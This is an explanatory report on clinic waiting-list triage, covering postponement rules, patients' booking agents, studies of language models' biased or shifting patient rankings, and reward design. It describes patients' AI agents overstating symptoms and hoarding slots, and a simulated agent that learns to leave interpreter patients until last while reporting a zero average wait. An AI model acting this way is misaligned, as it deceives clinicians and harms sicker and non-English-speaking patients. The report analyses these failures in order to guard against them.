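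Patients should not lose their place for declining an offer. If C turns down Thursday, the clinic learns only that Thursday doesn't suit C, not how much C would lose by waiting. A penalty would also encourage patients to accept appointments they can't keep, replacing early refusals with no-shows. At San Francisco, patients who declined could still receive later offers.

A patient who keeps refusing offers holds up everyone behind them if the slot is offered to one person at a time, but delays nobody if it is offered to a ranked batch. Sending more offers to the same person also achieves little. At Sutter, patients accepted 17.7% of first offers to move an appointment, but only 2.1% when they had already received five or more. After two or three refusals, staff should phone the patient, who may want a different clinician or may no longer need the visit.

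### When the clinic has to postpone patients

Sometimes the clinic cannot see all the patients it has already booked. Suppose instead that A to D are all booked for the Tuesday, but the clinician is ill that morning and a colleague can see only two of them. The other two must wait three more weeks.

| Patient | Days waited on Tuesday | Days waited after postponement | Position against target after postponement |
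|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 41 | 1 day left |
| B | 100 | 121 | 37 days over |
| C | 35 | 56 | 14 days over |
| D | 200 | 221 | 101 days over |

C should keep the appointment because C is in the most urgent category here and has waited longer than A, and an interpreter is hard to rebook. It is less clear who should get the second place. A is more urgent than B but would still be within the target after three weeks, whereas B is already past it. Before choosing, the clinic should ask whether anyone could come sooner at another site or time. A probably could, but if the clinic always moves the most flexible patient, A will be repeatedly inconvenienced for being helpful.

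Counting earlier postponements guards against this. At a minimum, the clinic should keep the original waiting time running. If it restarted B's wait at zero, B would lose all 150 points under the accumulating priority rule and fall behind the other three patients. A stronger rule would count each day of delay caused by the clinic twice. After the three-week delay, B would then have 1.5 × (121 + 21) = 213 points instead of 181.5, making a second postponement less likely but still possible.

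A ban on second postponements is easier to explain to patients but can produce worse results. If the clinic had already moved B and D once, the ban would force it to move A and C, its two most urgent patients. A sensible compromise is to require a clinician's approval before moving anyone a second time.

The clinic owes a displaced patient prompt notice, with an explanation in a language they can read and a new date in the same message. The patient must also have a real chance to ask for a different date. If the new date is past the target wait, a clinician should check whether the patient can safely wait that long. The record must show that the clinic cancelled, especially since the no-show model at Mount Sinai already overestimated the risk of a no-show for changed appointments. Some patients will have arranged leave or paid for travel, and the clinic should consider refunding costs they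 can't recover.

Scale AI's agent can move a booked patient to fit in a more urgent one. A clinic needs a stronger reason to do this than to move someone because a clinician is ill, since the booked patient has relied on an arrangement that the clinic is choosing to break. Preventing serious harm can justify the move, but filling the day more efficiently usually can't.

### Patients' own agents

Software like D's is spreading quickly. The booking site Zocdoc (2026), which opened to agents in October, requires them to register and get the patient's consent before booking or cancelling. Hughes reports that agent traffic on the site had grown nearly 30-fold since July, and Zocdoc's chief executive, Kharraz (2026), says in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that it had doubled roughly every ten days since early September. On 3 December, Pennic (2026) reported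 in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* that people could also book with more than 200,000 providers through Meta's Muse.

Providers pay Zocdoc a fee when it brings them new patients, including through agents, and some agent companies can earn revenue too. Kharraz describes the incentives as aligned, and they do all favour completed bookings, but none of these companies earns more when the sicker patient goes first. That matters a great deal when four people want the same appointment, though it may matter little where plenty are open.

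Making people race for appointments may favour those who value a slot most, since they will try hardest, but it also wastes everyone's effort. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (Noda and Okada, 2024) weighs these two effects. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many authorities opened vaccine bookings to all eligible people at once, which made speed the tie-breaker and often caused congestion.

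In one simulation, twice as many people want appointments as there are slots. When all the slots are alike, selecting people by how much effort they make to get one works best. With three or more kinds of slot, letting people choose in a fixed order that ignores effort does better, because even someone chosen without regard to effort can often find a slot that suits them well.

Thursday's slot is a single appointment, so this result doesn't rule out a race. But the argument for a race depends on quick replies taking effort, and D's software replies with almost no effort from D. D's quick reply therefore isn't evidence that D wants the visit more than C does. If every patient had an agent, a race would give the slot to the patient with the fastest one.

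Patients' agents could also book several appointments and cancel the spares later. The spares would be like outdated entries on a childcare waitlist, except that each would take up a real slot. Late cancellations would free more slots for other agents to grab.

In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, sees two options for health systems: block patients' agents or build their own. Blocking protects patients who don't have an agent, but it is hard to enforce when software can use a patient's login or make a phone call. It could also harm C, who might benefit more than D from an agent that translated offers and replied on time. A hospital that builds its own agent can give every patient the same help and control the rules, but patients may reasonably doubt that it will show them earlier appointments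 at other hospitals.

For scarce appointments, it is better to allow patients' agents but stop rewarding speed. Noda and Okada propose such a system for vaccine appointments. People register first, and the authority sets the order of invitations using its priority policy and a tie-breaker unrelated to effort. It then invites small groups in turn, and each person chooses from the remaining slots. D's agent could still register for D and choose a time, but it couldn't move D up the order.

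### Remedies for slot-grabbing and overstated symptoms

If the clinic collects replies for a set period before choosing, patients gain nothing by replying faster within that period, as with the ranked batch for Thursday's slot. But if the message is in English and C can't read it, C's chance in that example falls from 50% to zero and A's rises from 30% to 60%.

A 12-hour hold is impossible when a slot opens in the morning for that afternoon. A half-hour hold would remove the advantage of replying in seconds, but Sutter's results suggest that most people would still miss the message. For these slots, staff or the agent could phone patients in ranked order, starting with those who have said they can come at short notice.

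Identity checks solve a different problem. A clinic can stop D from holding three slots at once by linking each agent to a real patient and allowing one active booking per referral. This also makes it harder for scalpers to book appointments under false names and sell them. Noda and Okada cite research showing that a fixed order prevents scalping. One reason is that a cancelled slot goes to the next person in line, so a scalper can't pass it to a customer.

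These checks don't remove the advantage of replying quickly, since D is a real patient with a genuine referral and would pass them. They can also exclude C if patients can prove their identity only through the portal, so the clinic should allow a check by phone, with an interpreter, or in person.

Overstated symptoms are harder to deal with. An agent told to get the earliest appointment might describe mild pain as severe, or learn by trial and error which words lead to a more urgent category. The patient may never see what it wrote. People already exaggerate to get seen sooner, but software can do it every time with little effort. If most agents did this, symptom descriptions would become nearly useless for ranking patients, and those who were honest or played down their illness would fall behind.

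The clinic can limit the damage by letting only a clinician change an urgency category. A report of worse symptoms would then lead to a review, not an automatic move up. Suppose 100 patients report getting worse and 20 of them really have. Automatic upgrades would wrongly move up 80 people. Reviewing every report for five minutes would take a nurse more than eight hours, and some of the 20 could deteriorate while they waited.

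The clinic therefore has to set aside time for reviews and respond immediately to danger signs such as new chest pain. When a report would change who gets a slot, the nurse should speak to the patient, because a clinician who reads only the agent's message can be misled too. The clinic shouldn't penalise patients for false alarms, since some would then keep quiet about urgent symptoms.

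## What language models do when asked to choose between patients

So far, people have chosen the rule that decides whether A, B, C or D comes first. A clinic can also leave part of that choice to a language model, either on purpose or by giving it the patients' records without a rule. Researchers have tested how models make such choices, mostly in kidney allocation and emergency departments rather than on waiting lists. In one test, the model is asked which of two patients a hospital should schedule first, which is close to the decision about Thursday.

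### Blame and who gets treated

C has missed two visits, and a clinic might be tempted to hold that against C. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave language models a harsher version of this problem, in which two patients need the same kidney. One has never done anything to harm their health, and the other has a history, such as heavy drinking or smoking, that may have contributed to the illness.

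The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. The scenarios came from earlier research with human participants, so the researchers could compare the models' answers directly with people's.

Models and people rated patients almost equally responsible for their harmful behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 respectively on a five-point scale where 5 means definitely responsible. But 67.6% of the human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while models did so in 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most model configurations chose a random draw nearly every time. Models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

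The preference for a draw persisted when the option was reworded, for example as "flip a coin". In their written reasoning, models usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness, though such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Two models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit and never chose a draw, while GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people. A clinic that switched models could therefore change how it treats blame without noticing.

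The models' usual answer, a random draw, is a failure if the model is supposed to predict public opinion. As a clinic's policy, though, the draw looks better than the choice most human participants made, because it keeps blame out of the decision and the two patients were otherwise identical. Hosseini and colleagues don't take a side, and they point out that the participants were mostly Western and educated.

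This preference for drawing lots would be a fault if a model applied it to patients with unequal claims, such as A and C, or ignored a rule that the clinic had adopted. The study tested neither case. In an earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their own scenarios, in which the patients differed only in past behaviour.

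Models were also much more lenient towards patients who had no way of knowing about the risk, while people's answers barely changed. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of answers favouring the other patient fell from 37.4% to 12.6%. By analogy, a model might excuse C's missed visits if told that the clinic's letters were in a language C can't read. But if C's record shows two missed visits and no explanation, the model has no reason to be lenient.

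A model that won't punish C could still pass C over because it expects the appointment to do less good. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose a draw in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but it chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip replacement trials, where smoking hadn't caused the disease but made recovery harder. It might also treat missed visits as a sign that the next appointment would be wasted. The study didn't include missed appointments, so a clinic would have to test this itself.

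### How one extra fact changes the recommendation

In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to advise a hospital on which of two patients to schedule first. Both would eventually get treatment, which had an 85% chance of working for one patient (the favourite) and an 82.5% chance for the other (the runner-up). Success was worth about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or years of life weighted by quality, so the expected gain was about 17 QALYs for the favourite and 16.5 for the runner-up. The researchers told the models to focus on clinical considerations and to give a probability for each patient.

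The researchers then repeated the question with one added sentence, such as one saying that the favourite had no dependents and the runner-up was a primary caregiver. The model could see its first answer in one set-up but not in the other. Testing four models with eight kinds of added fact gave 32 comparisons between the set-ups. The effect of the added fact clearly differed in 16 of them, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 of those 16, the added fact moved the model further towards the runner-up when the model could see its first answer. It moved the model less far in the other five, four of which involved DeepSeek V4 Flash.

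GPT-5-mini changed its recommendation most often. The table shows how much each added fact increased the share of runs in which it recommended the runner-up.

| Fact added about the runner-up | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Primary caregiver | +81 points | +2.5 points |
| Lower income | +64 points | +2.5 points |
| Minority background | +45 points | +5 points |

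The figures with the answer hidden come only from the scheduling question with the small clinical gap, where this model was easiest to sway, so a comparison on the same question might show an even larger difference.

When the earlier answer was visible, caregiving, parenthood and lower income moved all four models towards the patient with that attribute, and minority background generally did too. Models tended to move towards the younger patient. Veteran status and first-generation status had mixed effects, and sex had no meaningful effect. The size of the shifts varied a great deal. GPT-5.2 switched to the runner-up in at most 20% of runs under any condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift for caregiving, but its initial lean towards the favourite was often so strong that only 19% of runs switched.

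Loaded wording made some of these effects stronger. When the researchers described the runner-up as disadvantaged or marginalised, or stressed family responsibilities, GPT-5-mini switched in more than 88% of runs on each of the three attributes they tested. Repeating the question or adding an irrelevant fact, such as whether a case number was odd or even, had no measurable effect. When the researchers gave the social attribute to the favourite instead, the models tended to move towards the favourite. The models were therefore responding to the content of the sentence, not just to being asked twice.

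Gibson and colleagues suggest that when a model is asked again with one new fact, it infers that the fact is supposed to matter. Clinics often learn facts about patients one at a time. Suppose the agent ranks C first, and A later mentions looking after an elderly parent. The clinic's rule gives no points for this, but an agent that reconsiders with its earlier ranking in view might move A ahead of C. Hiding the earlier ranking would help with some models, but DeepSeek V4 Flash often shifted its answer more when it couldn't see its first one. It would be safer to keep such facts out of the ranking step and use them only to find a suitable time for A.

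The researchers also ran small checks on other models, using caregiving and income, the two facts that had changed models' choices most. Neither fact changed the choices of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6, and caregiving slightly changed those of GPT-5.4-mini. These results are encouraging, but the checks covered only two of the eight facts and only the case where choices were easiest to sway.

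### Bias in judging urgency

A model that assigns urgency categories, as Scale AI's agent does, can change the order of patients even if ordinary code ranks them. For example, if a model classified C's referral as P3 instead of P2, C's score would fall from 140 to 52.5 under the invented rates for accumulating priority, and C would drop from second place to last.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the description of the patient but not the clinical facts. They collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.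 They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes, and all nine models showed these patterns.

Bias in a model can therefore move disadvantaged patients up the list as well as down. But an unnecessary psychiatric assessment still harms the patient, and moving someone up the list for no clinical reason moves others back.

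Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether a patient's gender affects how urgent models judge a case to be. They used records from a Boston hospital to build 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated every case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. The two ratings differed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, 11.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super.

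When DeepSeek V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio for Gemini 3 Flash was 1.34. Nemotron leaned slightly towards rating men as less urgent, but most of its changes cancelled out on average, although individual patients could still get the wrong rating. An earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, which Young and Matthews cite, found a smaller effect. Its model gave identical cases a less severe rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

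DeepSeek V3.1 tended to give the same case lower priority when the patient was a woman instead of a man. A check on group averages could have missed this, because the model's ratings were about equally well calibrated for men and women against actual hospital admissions.

Hiding the patient's name, age and gender helped. Gemini's ratings then changed in only 0.5% of pairs, about as often as when it rated the same case twice, and it agreed with human triage almost as well as before. DeepSeek's bias against women also disappeared, but part of it returned when the researchers put age back in. A clinic can't always leave age out, because it often matters medically. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with human triage, and four changed their ratings more often when the patient's gender changed.

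Telling a model to ignore personal details is less reliable than removing them. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) told ten openly available models to disregard a list of details, including race, language and insurance. They then added one such detail at a time to 352 children's emergency cases. When the detail was race or language, GPT-OSS-120B changed its triage rating 53% of the time, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medical use, did so 40% of the time.

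The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on triage cases. Across all the added details, its ratings then changed 5.3% of the time, down from 16.0%. The language results are the most relevant to C.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Added detail | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Original | Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
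| Fine-tuned | Speaks English | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Needs an interpreter | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The original model would probably have favoured C over an English speaker with the same symptoms, while the fine-tuned one treated them nearly alike. The fine-tuned model still responded to new information, raising the urgency in every case when a seizure was added. But it also rated 10.5% of cases as less urgent after reading that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend, which would be a problem in an agent working for an overloaded clinic.

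### Asking models to set the weights

Overbooking software needs weights for waiting, idle time and overtime. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of language-model agents could supply these weights. Three agents running on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played the roles of intake, provider and scheduler. Each rated the importance of all three from 1 to 9 for ten invented clinics under different conditions.

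The agents' first ratings made sense. They rated waiting 0.5 to 0.7 points higher when the description showed longer waits, and overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher when it showed more overtime. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, each agent also gave more weight than the others did to the goal that matched its role, the intake agent to waiting, the provider agent to overtime and the scheduler agent to idle time.

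The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds of discussion. When they exchanged only scores, the difference between roles clearly remained in three of the 12 combinations and reversed in six. When they exchanged arguments as well, it remained in one and reversed in three. The extra weight they gave to waiting in clinics with long waits also shrank, from an average of 0.59 points to 0.29 with scores alone and 0.19 with arguments. A manager who set up such a discussion to represent both patients and staff could end up with agents that no longer represented either. Moving each agent's scores part of the way towards the average preserved all 12 differences, because this can't reverse the order of the scores.

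In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate over hospital beds, drugs and nursing time. The agents could reach a joint allocation that met fairness criteria neither had met alone. The experiments used older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

The agents' weights varied enough to change schedules. In one simulated session with seven patients, the average weights from the clinics with high overtime produced a schedule with 50 minutes of total waiting and 6 minutes of overtime. A more cautious method, which guards against the worst case within the range of the agents' weights, produced one with 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime. The two methods gave different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons.

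Boresta and colleagues also tried to infer how much weight agents gave to competing goals from their choices. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B chose between pairs of emergency department plans, in which one plan had shorter waits and the other needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a consistent agent would choose the same plan twice. The 9B agents did this for only 19–26% of pairs and the 27B agents for 29–61%, because they often picked whichever plan came first. In a separate check, the 9B agents sometimes chose a plan that was worse on both counts, but only when it was listed first.

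These models are fairly small and were run without extended reasoning when choosing between plans, so stronger models may do better. But a booking system has to list patients in some order. If it lists A to D alphabetically, an agent with this tendency would favour A. An agent that decides two patients deserve equal chances should therefore use ordinary code to make the random draw.

### Building a schedule that obeys the rules

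Models can do much better when the task is to follow explicit rules. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.4 schedule 1,400 simulated new patients on three radiotherapy machines over 260 working days. The rules covered which machines could treat each patient, when a first treatment could start, and how far apart to place two treatments on the same day. The model worked from written instructions, without running code or an optimisation program. A separate program confirmed that the schedules met all the hard rules.

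The researchers had to work extensively on the instructions to get this result. In early trials on separate data, the model sometimes left patients unscheduled when there was room for them, because it looked for a valid schedule rather than a complete one. It also left unnecessary gaps and scheduled one machine to finish hours before the others. It applied rules inconsistently when the prompt stated them only once, so the researchers repeated the important ones.

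With the final prompt, the model could also follow a new preference written in plain English. When the researchers asked it to keep patients on the same machine, the share of consecutive treatments that switched machines fell from 52.4% to 9.4%. It still kept 98.8% of treatments within the preferred one-hour window each week. Conventional optimisation programs met the hard rules too, but generally kept fewer treatments within that window. The researchers hadn't fully tuned those programs, so the comparison doesn't show that a language model is the better scheduler.

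They also compared the methods on six weeks of real workload, covering 2,043 appointments. The clinic's own schedule kept 86.7% of treatments within the one-hour window and ran into overtime on 20% of days. ChatGPT's schedules kept at least 99.5% within the window and needed no overtime. But the clinic's staff may have faced constraints that the test left out.

The aim of this test was to fit everyone in, so the model didn't have to decide whose need was greater. In some trials the researchers deliberately sent more new patients than there were starting slots. The model always reported the conflict and suggested remedies, such as moving patients to the next valid day, but the researchers didn't assess whom it would move. They also left out cancellations, urgent additions and contact with patients, which are most of the work of filling the Thursday slot. Each schedule took about five minutes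 to produce, which might be too slow for a patient waiting on the phone.

### From test cases to a live waiting list

None of these studies followed an agent as it filled freed slots in a working clinic. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar and colleagues next planned to simulate multistep conversations and pilot models in hospitals.

Many of the models are also out of date. Omar and colleagues published in April 2025, so their nine models are at least 20 months old. Newer versions have replaced GPT-4.1-Nano, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and ChatGPT 5.4, and none of the studies tested GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to the models a clinic would buy now. But a hospital may keep using an older or smaller model to save money or to keep patient data on its own computers. Larger models also weren't reliably less biased in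 Aljohani and colleagues' study, so a clinic can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

The studies are more useful for predicting where an agent is likely to go wrong. Gibson and colleagues found that added facts mattered most when the two patients were clinically close and had no meaningful effect when the gap was 5 QALYs. An agent is therefore unlikely to put D ahead of a P1 patient because D has children, but it might put A ahead of C for that reason. Many contested choices on a waiting list are this close, because a clinician has already judged patients in the same category about equally urgent.

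Textbook cases can make a model look more consistent than it would be in practice. When Aljohani and colleagues added race or language to the cases, GPT-OSS-120B kept its original rating 74% of the time with textbook cases but only 47% of the time with cases from a real hospital.

Small errors also add up on a real waiting list. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent fills 20 freed slots a week and an irrelevant fact changes one choice in 20. About 50 slots a year would then go to the wrong patient. The same people could lose out repeatedly, because notes about family or language stay in the record, as do the agent's own entries, such as "no response", and can affect every later decision about those patients. A test that presents each pair of patients once can't measure this buildup.

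Most of the tests also required the model to answer immediately. A real agent could ask C whether Thursday suits, or refer a close decision to staff. That could make it safer than the tests suggest, if it recognises which decisions are close.

A clinic can avoid much of this risk by ranking patients in ordinary code and using the model to contact them and arrange their visits. Then A's message about an elderly parent can't move A ahead of C. The model could still affect the order through the information it records. For example, its summary of C's referral might leave out a symptom that would have put C in a more urgent category.

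## Teaching an agent the norms of triage

A clinic that ranks patients in ordinary code still has to choose the rule, and its agent will meet cases the rule doesn't cover. Both problems concern triage norms, the rules and accepted practices about who should be seen first and why. For Thursday's slot, the norms might be that the most urgent patient goes first, that the longest wait breaks ties, and that C's missed visits don't count. A developer could build these norms into an agent in five ways.

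| Approach | What goes in | What the agent learns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | A formula | Nothing, since the code does the ranking | Wrong or missing facts |
| Policy in the instructions | The rule in plain English | Nothing lasting, since the model reads the policy each time | Uneven or mistaken readings |
| Imitation | Records of past bookings | The habits of past bookers | Old biases continue |
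| Pairwise choices | Clinicians' answers about pairs of patients | How much each fact matters to them | Unsteady answers, or weight on the wrong facts |
| Reward in a simulated clinic | A simulation and a way of scoring it | Whatever raises the score | The score leaves out something important |

A clinic can also combine these, for example by estimating weights from clinicians' choices and then putting the weights in code.

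### Rules in code and policies in plain English

When code ranks the patients, the model only gathers facts and talks to people. A manager can run the rule on any pair of patients to see who comes first, and a change to the rule takes effect everywhere at once. But the code can't account for a symptom that the model failed to record, and it can't handle cases its author didn't foresee, such as a referral that arrives without a category.

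A model with a written policy can handle unforeseen cases by interpreting the policy, but it may also do so in cases the clinic thought were settled. "Put urgent patients first, but don't let anyone wait too long" could mean strict priority, which picks C, or accumulating priority, which picks B. A programmer would have to choose one before writing the code, whereas a language model might switch between them from one day to the next.

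Clearer wording helps but doesn't guarantee obedience, as Aljohani and colleagues found when they told models to disregard race and language.

### Copying past bookings

The clinic can train the agent on booking records it already has, but these show what bookers did, which may differ from what the clinic wanted.

Suppose the records contain 100 cases in which two P2 patients had waited equally long and only one needed an interpreter, and that bookers gave the slot to the English speaker in 60 of them. A model that always picks the English speaker matches the records 60% of the time. One that picks the English speaker with 60% probability matches them only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training for accuracy therefore favours the first model, which turns a 60–40 habit into a fixed rule.

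The records also rarely explain a choice. Perhaps no interpreter was free on some of those days, which is a problem the clinic could fix, but a model trained on the outcomes could learn to put patients like C second. Deleting the biased bookings would help, but to identify them the clinic would already need to know the norm, and then it could write that norm into the code instead.

### Learning from choices between pairs of patients

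Clinicians often find it easier to say which of two patients should go first than to give a number for how much urgency matters. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each patient *i* a positive score *p*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of someone choosing *i* over *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Suppose 20 clinicians compare A, B and C in pairs, seeing only each patient's category and days waited. Twelve choose C over A, 15 choose C over B, and 13 choose A over B. These answers are invented. Only the ratios between scores matter, so C's score can be 1. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of A and B. The best-fitting scores make each patient's expected number of wins equal the actual number. C won 27 times and B won 12 times, so

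20/(1 + *a*) + 20/(1 + *b*) = 27

20*b*/(1 + *b*) + 20*b*/(*a* + *b*) = 12

The solution is about 0.65 for A and 0.34 for B. With these scores, the model predicts that 60.5% of clinicians would choose C over A, 74.5% would choose C over B, and 65.5% would choose A over B. All three predictions are within a percentage point of the real answers.

The scores also show how these clinicians trade urgency against waiting. C and A differ only by 15 days of waiting, so if the logarithm of the score rises steadily with time, each day adds about 0.029 to it. B has waited 65 days longer than C but has a lower score, which makes the step from P3 to P2 worth about 2.9, or roughly 100 days of waiting, a figure that a manager can question. If the step from P4 to P3 were worth the same, D would score about 0.32, just behind B. But 20 answers per pair are far too few to rely on. The 95% confidence interval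 for the share choosing C over A runs from 36% to 81%.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants, and several sets of swaps can tie. The researchers asked 100 people which facts about patients should count and kept the three most popular: age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between patients in all 28 pairs of eight profiles. They chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and a 70-year-old who had drunk heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

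Freedman and colleagues used the resulting scores only to break ties, so nobody's preference could reduce the number of transplants. In a simulation, about 62% of patients were matched with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients with the highest-scoring profile were matched almost twice as often as those with the lowest. The scores almost only affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order changed the results very little.

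A Bradley–Terry score measures how often people choose a patient, not how much the patient's treatment matters. The top profile scored more than four times as high as the second, but that doesn't mean treating one patient with the top profile is as important as treating four with the second. A clinic should include waiting time in the comparisons, as in the example with A, B and C, rather than add points for waiting to these scores.

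The method also reproduces whatever people hold against patients. Participants counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted skin cancer. Clinicians who saw C's missed visits might count those against C, and the fitted weights would then penalise C in every later decision. Freedman and colleagues recruited their participants online and don't recommend using the results in a real exchange.

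### Coin flips and changed answers

Most surveys of this kind make people choose even when they would rather not. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and let one group answer "flip a coin". The group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. The other group chose the coin flip for 30% of its answers and gave the more popular patient 89% of the remaining votes. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77%. Neither figure matches the 83%, so people who would have preferred a coin flip weren't simply choosing at random when they had to choose.

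McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly prefer the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A clinic that makes its staff choose between such patients could therefore end up with a strong rule based on a difference that hardly anyone thinks should matter.

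People also have different reasons for not choosing. In a second survey, the researchers fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. For 27% of them, the best-fitting explanation was that they flipped the coin when the patients were nearly equal. For 21%, it was that both patients had strong claims. A nurse with the first reason might be happy with a lottery between A and C, while a nurse with the second might want the clinic to find another slot. The survey should therefore include a question about why nurses decline to choose.

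Training a language model on people's choices doesn't fully solve this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), the earlier study by Dickerson and colleagues, fine-tuning brought models' answers closer to people's and made the models decline to choose more often, but they still misjudged when to decline. The researchers suggest training models to match the whole spread of human answers instead of only the most common one.

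The same person may also answer differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the case. On the three controversial cases, they departed from it 12–14% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Answers changed most when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

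Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of this disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of an imaginary person who always followed one rule agreed on 89%.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people for three to five sessions, and they changed 6–20% of their repeated answers, depending on the case. Models trained on one person's answers made more mistakes when that person was inconsistent. With one method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Predictions for the least consistent group also generally got worse as time passed after training.

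Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which. A developer who gives extra weight to the latest answers would be making a mistake if the participants were just tired.

These participants were members of the public, and clinicians may be more consistent. A clinic can check by showing its clinicians some of the same cases again a week later. If a clinician gives their usual answer 85% of the time, and each answer is independent, two answers to the same question will differ about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). No model could match that clinician's answers to such cases more than 85% of the time on average, so a developer who reports 95% agreement has probably tested mostly easy cases. When a clinician's answers differ, the clinic should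 show them both answers and ask for a reason.

### Rewards in a simulated clinic

A developer can also let an agent practise in a simulated clinic, where it tries different bookings and learns which ones earn a higher reward. A reward for short average waits can teach the agent to leave complex patients until last, even though the reward seems sensible.

Suppose a clinic has ten half-hour slots a day. Every day it gets ten new patients who need one slot each and one who needs two because the visit goes through an interpreter, so it is two slots short. The table uses these invented figures to compare two policies over 100 days, and assumes that the clinic sees patients with the same visit length in order of arrival.

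| | Short visits first | Long visits first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen each day | 10 short visits | 1 long visit and 8 short ones |
| Still waiting after 100 days | 100, all needing long visits | 200, all needing short visits |
| Longest wait so far | About 100 days | About 20 days |
| Average wait of patients seen | 0 days | About 9 days |

An agent rewarded for keeping the list short would learn the first policy, because a long visit uses two slots to remove one person from the list. An agent rewarded for a short average wait among patients seen would learn it too. That agent could report an average wait of zero without having seen anyone who needed an interpreter. This could happen even if the data contained no bias against those patients.

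Research simulations can have the same gap. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) trained an agent for a department that does heart ultrasounds on children. The design counts how many patients are waiting but not how long each has waited, so a child who has just arrived counts the same as one who has waited all morning. The researchers suggest adding individual waiting times and a penalty for long waits.

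In the invented clinic, the agent could receive such a penalty each day, equal to the total number of days that all waiting patients have waited so far. On day 100, the penalty would be 5,050 points if short visits went first and 2,100 if long visits went first. Over the first three days, however, putting short visits first gives a lower total penalty, 10 points against 12, so an agent trained only on three-day simulations could learn the wrong policy from a sensible penalty.

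The penalty also has to reflect urgency, or a P4 patient's tenth day of waiting would count the same as a P2 patient's. Someone must therefore choose weights much like those in a priority score. Practice in a simulation can help an agent find a good schedule for given weights, but it can't determine which weights are fair.

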